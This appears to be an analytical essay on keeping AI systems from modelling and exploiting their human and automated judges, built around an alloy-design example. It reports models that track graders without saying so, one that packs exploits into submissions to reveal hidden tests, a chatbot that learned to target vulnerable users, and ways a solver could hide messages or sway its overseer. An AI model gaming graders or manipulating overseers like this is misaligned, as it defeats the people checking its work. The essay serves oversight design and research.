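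Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from inside other models. In around 5% of a sample of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers steered the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it score. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

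The graders in these studies are mostly programs, but language models also represent people. Holmov and colleagues showed that editing a model's representation of its user changes its answers, and that three separately trained language models represent their users in similar ways. The similarity may come from similar human text or from similar feedback training. Either explanation could apply to every system in these experiments, because each was trained on a great deal of human writing before being rewarded. The results are therefore good evidence about training a language model on verdicts. For a solver trained only on data about metals, the best guide is a calculation of how much the verdicts can reveal about the judge, which is an error profile and not much more.

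### Removing the reward for knowing the judge

The builders could keep the engineer's verdicts out of training. The simulator and the testing machine would score the solver, and her verdicts would decide only what the company does with each alloy. This removes the direct reward for exploiting her blind spots, but the builders may still favor versions that exploit them when they discard versions she dislikes. To reduce this effect, the company could have one engineer judge versions during development and another judge the final version, and never use the second engineer's verdicts to choose between versions. This works only for blind spots the two don't share. Keeping verdicts out of training also means the presenter can't learn from experience that its pages confuse people, so somebody has to notice the problem and rewrite the pages.

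The builders could also score each output only by its immediate result. If they score the page and the alloy search separately, the presenter gets no credit when an easier target helps the solver later, so it has no incentive to talk the engineer into one. Under Theorem 2, success at immediate goals doesn't show that a system has a detailed model of its environment. But training can reward such a model even where success doesn't require it. In the therapy setting of Williams and colleagues, each conversation consisted of a single reply, and the chatbot still learned to pick out vulnerable users. The builders might also bring back the longer-term incentive by accident, for instance by keeping whichever version of the presenter gets the most approvals over a month. A version that gradually made the engineer less careful would do well by that measure.

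The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a more radical scheme called the *counterfactual oracle*, in which the system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the solver predicts how long a bar of each new alloy will last under load. A random device erases 1% of the predictions before anyone sees them. For those alloys, a machine casts a bar, tests it, and rewards the solver according to how close the prediction was. The engineer reads the other 99%, for which the solver gets the same fixed reward whatever it wrote. If E is the event that the device erases the prediction, the solver does best to choose the answer a that maximizes

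E[R(a, outcome) | E],

where R is the reward for accuracy. Since nobody reads the answer when E occurs, its effect on a reader can't change this value. A solver that cares only about its reward has nothing to gain by persuading anyone.

The scheme provides little training, because 10,000 predictions yield only about 100 rewards. It also trains the solver to predict what happens if nobody reads the answer, which may differ from what happens if someone does. A forecast that the company will run out of hafnium in March could be accurate if the device erases it but wrong if a manager reads it and orders more.

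For questions of value, no machine can measure the right answer. The builders could ask the engineer whether an easier weld is worth 2% more weight, without showing her the system's erased answer, and reward the system if the two answers agree. The system would have no incentive to influence her but a strong one to predict her, so the training would build a value model along with an error profile. The scheme is even less suited to training a presenter, because a page is useful only for its effect on the reader, which nobody can measure if no one reads the page.

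## Can the model of the judge be kept out of the part that does the work?

The main reply to the objection is that although somebody or something has to model the judge, it needn't be the part that invents alloys. The builders can hardly keep all knowledge of the engineer away from whatever writes her page, but they may still be able to keep it away from the solver. A presenter that can only describe alloys might mislead her about one, but it can't design one to fail where she never looks.

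The builders could leave modelling the judge to the metallurgist who designs the form, to a human intermediary who reads the solver's output and briefs the engineer, to a separate, weaker AI presenter, or to a presenter that may use only simple, approved models of people.

| Arrangement | Levels inside the machine | Protection that survives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | 0 | No part of the machine has a model to aim with. | The page misses whatever has no row. |
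| Human intermediary | 0 | The same, and a second person checks the work. | He is slow and has blind spots of his own. |
| Separate, weaker presenter | 2 to 4, and easily 5 | The solver can't aim at the engineer, though the presenter can. | The presenter may not understand the solver's findings. |
| Approved models only | 1 to 3 | Overseers can read the whole model. | The pages fit her less well, and someone must police the limit. |

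The form protects her best, as long as the metallurgist revises it without the solver's help. If he asks the solver which of its discoveries should get a new row, the solver is choosing part of the page.

A human intermediary can notice a discovery that nobody foresaw and explain it to this particular engineer. He may know exactly how to persuade her, but none of that knowledge is in the machine. He also checks the alloys himself. Take the solver that knows her blind spots, so that she passes 95% of good alloys and 80% of bad ones. If he passes 95% of the good and 5% of the bad, and his mistakes are independent of hers, the probability that an alloy is good once both have passed it is

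(0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71,

compared with 0.12 when she judges alone. If he also forgets about salt air and passes the same bad alloys as she does, it is 0.11. And he can't read millions of simulations either. If he has time for a hundred pages, something must choose the hundred, and he is now the judge at a somewhat thicker interface.

### A presenter that does no engineering

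Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a plan for a separate presenter in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015; MDL stands for minimum description length). The plan starts with an AI that can already improve other AI systems and whose workings nobody understands. The builders tell it to make the smallest system that can still learn. A system under pressure to be small will drop vocabulary and historical facts, because they take up space and a teacher can supply them later. It can't work them out from mathematics either, any more than it can work out which language its users speak. The builders then teach different subjects to separate copies of this nearly empty learner, and control what each copy receives.

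An appendix applies the plan to engineering, with three interface programs that do no engineering themselves. A "chat-and-sketch-bot" talks to the user and has information about her language, her field and her preference settings. It passes diagrams and tables of requirements to a specification generator, which produces a formal, essentially physical description of the task for the design programs to work from. In the other direction, an explanation generator turns physical descriptions into something the bot can present, and may report that a requirement is ambiguous or impossible to meet.

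The engineer could tell such a bot that she wants "something the welders won't hate". The bot has to know something about welders to interpret this, but the solver receives only a limit on cracking after a weld at a certain temperature. That limit still carries a little information about people. Drexler grants that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system might infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world. He also grants that safe parts can form a dangerous whole, and that designing a circuit and planning a strategy are on one continuum.

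Making the presenter weaker than the solver should make it easier to inspect and worse at manipulation. *Bounded AI might be viable*, by Mateusz, describes an extreme version called "Sumerian Containment". The builders train a scientist AI only on scientific texts translated into Sumerian. A less capable reporter AI translates its output into English, but only if the output is about medical research, and people may interact with the scientist only through the reporter. To manipulate anyone, the scientist would first have to trick the reporter. If it escaped, it would struggle to manipulate people online, and its use of Sumerian there would give it away. Mateusz doesn't necessarily take the proposal seriously. The proposal hides English from the scientist, but a medical paper in Sumerian still describes patients and doctors. A reporter too weak to follow the science could also be easy to trick.

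### A presenter with an approved model

The builders could instead limit what the presenter may represent, as in the behaviorist genie. In Arbital's account, the designers would have to catch every attempt to model anything that humans even partly affect, such as the price of hafnium, which depends on what miners and buyers decide. According to the same entry, an AI that tries to open a new subject every second will be very hard to supervise if people have to approve each one by hand.

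Limiting only the presenter is easier because its task is small. Suppose it has a list of 200 technical topics, with a tick beside each one the engineer has studied, and a rule to explain any unticked topic. An overseer can read the list in a few minutes. The list is a crude knowledge model, and it can't represent her false belief about hafnium. To keep it from becoming an influence model, the builders would have to allow only one wording for each explanation, so that the presenter can't learn which wording gets more yeses.

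### How information about the judge reaches the solver

Making the solver and the presenter separate programs doesn't isolate the solver from the engineer's judgments if the builders train the two together. If they reward the pair whenever the engineer says yes, training pushes the solver towards alloys she approves, just as it would without a presenter. Hiding her verdicts from the solver doesn't help if the solver is rewarded whenever the presenter puts one of its alloys on the page. When the presenter picks alloys by predicting her approval, its picks work like a reward model's scores, and the solver can train on millions of them.

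A solver rewarded in this way may also learn to write for the presenter. For example, it may discover that the presenter prefers reports with many decimal places. If the presenter prefers them because the engineer trusts precise figures, the solver has learned how to influence her from what seems to be a fact about a program. The builders could avoid this by letting the solver report only a composition, a heat treatment and a list of test results, in a set order and with a set number of digits. A malicious solver could still hide a message in its choice among equally good alloys, but the message would have to be much shorter.

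Her answers must also go back to the solver to steer its search, and over a thousand pages they can reveal the kinds of mistakes she makes. Drexler's remedy is to restart the solver from the same saved state for every task, which erases what it has learned about her. This would also erase what it has learned about metals, so he adds a catalogue of earlier designs and a curator program that admits them for novelty and performance. If the catalogue held only alloys that the engineer had approved, a restarted solver could infer her preferences from it, and some of her mistakes too. The company should therefore store every alloy that passes the physical tests, whether or not she liked it.

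### Choosing the most pleasing of k alloys

Even a solver that knows nothing about the engineer can't protect the audit if the presenter chooses the alloys it predicts she is most likely to approve. In the original example, 10% of the solver's candidates are good. The engineer passes 14% of all candidates, of which 9.5% are good and 4.5% are bad, again as shares of all candidates. We can divide the bad ones she passes into two groups. The first, 3.5% of all candidates, looks about as convincing as the good alloys. The second, 1% of all candidates, fails in salt air but closely resembles an alloy she has trusted for years, and she finds these alloys more convincing than any good one.

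The presenter predicts her perfectly, looks at k random candidates, and shows her the one she will like best. The probability that none of the k is a false friend of the trusted alloy is 0.99ᵏ, and the probability that she would pass none of them is 0.86ᵏ. Of the other alloys she passes, 9.5 in 13 are good, so

P(good | approved) = (9.5/13) × (0.99ᵏ − 0.86ᵏ) / (1 − 0.86ᵏ).

| Candidates the presenter looks at (k) | How often she approves | Probability that an approved alloy is good |
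|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 78% | 0.64 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 0.27 |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 0.10 |

At k = 200, choosing by her approval is no better than picking one of the solver's alloys at random, and at larger k it is worse. Neither she nor the solver has changed. The harm comes from taking the top of her ranking, which in this example is where her worst mistakes are. If she found all the alloys she passes equally convincing, the probability would stay at 0.68 however large k became.

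k can be very large because there are millions of alloys to choose from. The builders can prevent this kind of selection by having a fixed physical test rank the alloys before the presenter sees any of them, so that the presenter only describes the winner. It could still write 200 descriptions of that alloy and show her the one she would find most pleasing, which would probably not mention salt air. So it also needs to choose its words by some criterion other than how much they please her.

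### Advice that ignores its chance of acceptance

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offers one. An adviser that wants results has a reason to get its advice accepted, so it will tend to distort the costs and risks. Drexler would have it optimize for the result on the condition that the client accepts. If a rejected alloy is worth nothing, an adviser that wants results chooses the advice a that maximizes

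P(accepted | a) × V(a),

where V(a) is what the alloy is worth once accepted. Let alloy A be worth $8 million with a 50% chance of acceptance, and alloy B $5 million with a 90% chance. The products are $4 million and $4.5 million, so the adviser recommends B, unless it can talk the engineer into A. Drexler's adviser looks only at V(a) and recommends A. It gains nothing by persuading her and doesn't have to estimate her chance of accepting, so this part of its task requires no influence model.

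An adviser whose objective ignores acceptance also has no incentive to be clear, even though she may turn down A because the page confused her. Drexler adds that competition can undo the scheme. If customers buy whichever adviser they find most appealing, they are choosing the most pleasing of k presenters, and the market will favour advisers that mislead.

By 2019 Drexler no longer thought that safety always required narrow knowledge. He still saw a use for tight limits, but gave the example of machine translation, where a system learns from text on every subject yet only translates. He also proposed deliberately building models of what people in general value and approve of, as separate components, from news, fiction, law, philosophy and other records of how people react to events.

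The danger of such a model depends on how its builders use it. Drexler suggests using it to drop designs that people would predictably object to. A light filter might remove an alloy that poisons the people who handle it. A strict one leaves only designs the engineer is sure to approve, so her verdict adds almost nothing. He also suggests consulting a person when the model predicts that she would be concerned but can't predict whether she would approve. This seems the better use for a thin interface, because the prediction determines which question she gets but leaves the answer to her. However, she won't be consulted about concerns that the model fails to predict.

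### Approving a specification before the search

The engineer could also give her judgement before there are any alloys to choose among. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the turbine blades, the specification might allow at most one blade in a million to crack within 10,000 hours under stated conditions. The engineer approves this specification, and the solver later returns an alloy with a certificate. She is never shown a choice of alloys, so an alloy can't be selected because it pleases her most.

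These designs rely on a narrow formal channel for protection, not on the solver's ignorance of human psychology. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, they are meant for systems that may no longer be safe to deal with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could write a specification that rules out such exploitation, or a mathematical description of psychology broad enough to be sure of containing the truth. The alloy company can mostly avoid this problem because its specification is about metal, but the planners of a transit system have to include passengers' behaviour in their world model.

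Critics also doubt the guarantees themselves. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody must show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Defenders can answer that the framework allows for uncertainty and may certify only an upper limit on the probability of harm. That fairly answers a demand for perfection, but a limit calculated from wrong corrosion tables is still wrong. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strongest for materials and weakest for software, where what the proof describes is very close to what runs.

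ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has been testing the idea through a £59 million programme, described in its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme first set out, in 2024, to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". It has since moved away from this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general frontier models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned towards cybersecurity. One reason it gave was that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become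 openly available.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027 and is building open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware designs and control systems. She cites an earlier American programme in which verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

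The new plan still needs a presenter. Ammann expects that as machines check more of the work, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit. The programme therefore funds work on an "interaction layer" that brings up the decisions people have to make, looks for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and helps people express goals they have never put into words. A program can find counterexamples without a model of its reader, but to help the engineer express an unspoken goal, it has to guess what she wants. Approving specifications therefore moves the value model to an earlier stage but doesn't remove it. It does let her approve one specification for a whole search, before the solver has a solution it could try to persuade her to accept.

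### Solvers that have already read about people

Drexler's plan starts with a learner that knows almost nothing, whereas the strongest general systems of 2026 developed from language models trained on human writing. ARIA has decided to rely on general frontier models, so its agents will also know a great deal about people. Ammann plans to use agents without trusting them blindly, though she says how much they can contribute still depends on how reliable and aligned they are. If a company used a frontier model as the solver, it could withhold the engineer's name and all her verdicts, but the solver might still know from textbooks and accident reports that engineers tend to forget about salt air.

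Mateusz argues that builders could leave the unwanted knowledge out, since training for drug research needn't cover politics or society, and cites AlphaFold as a useful system with narrow abilities. But his imagined laboratory assistant must also understand the research literature and search the internet while lacking any good model of human psychology, and those requirements are hard to combine. He also points to the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, such as one that could answer doctoral-level questions but not play perfect noughts and crosses. Those gaps appeared by accident, so they are weak evidence that builders can choose where gaps occur.

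Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge give some idea of what is possible. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts on hazardous biology out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities, but they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. *Unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge after training, has done worse. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. This restored 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning on the other removed facts.

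Filtering information about people out of the training data would be much harder than filtering out hazardous biology, which makes up a small and fairly recognisable part of it. Almost any text reveals something about its author and intended readers, even a paper on nickel alloys. A filter strict enough to remove all of this would leave only measurements, equations and simulations, so the builders would be training a narrow solver from the start. They would still need the narrow channel, because a solver that can use anything in its prompt could learn about the engineer from a single careless comment.

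A company in 2026 might therefore reverse Drexler's balance of strength by using a narrow solver for the alloys and a general language model to present them to the engineer. The solver would have no information about her, but the presenter would be the most capable part of the system and have the most information about people. The builders couldn't rely on the presenter's weakness to protect her, so they would have to restrict its choices, starting with which alloys it may show her.
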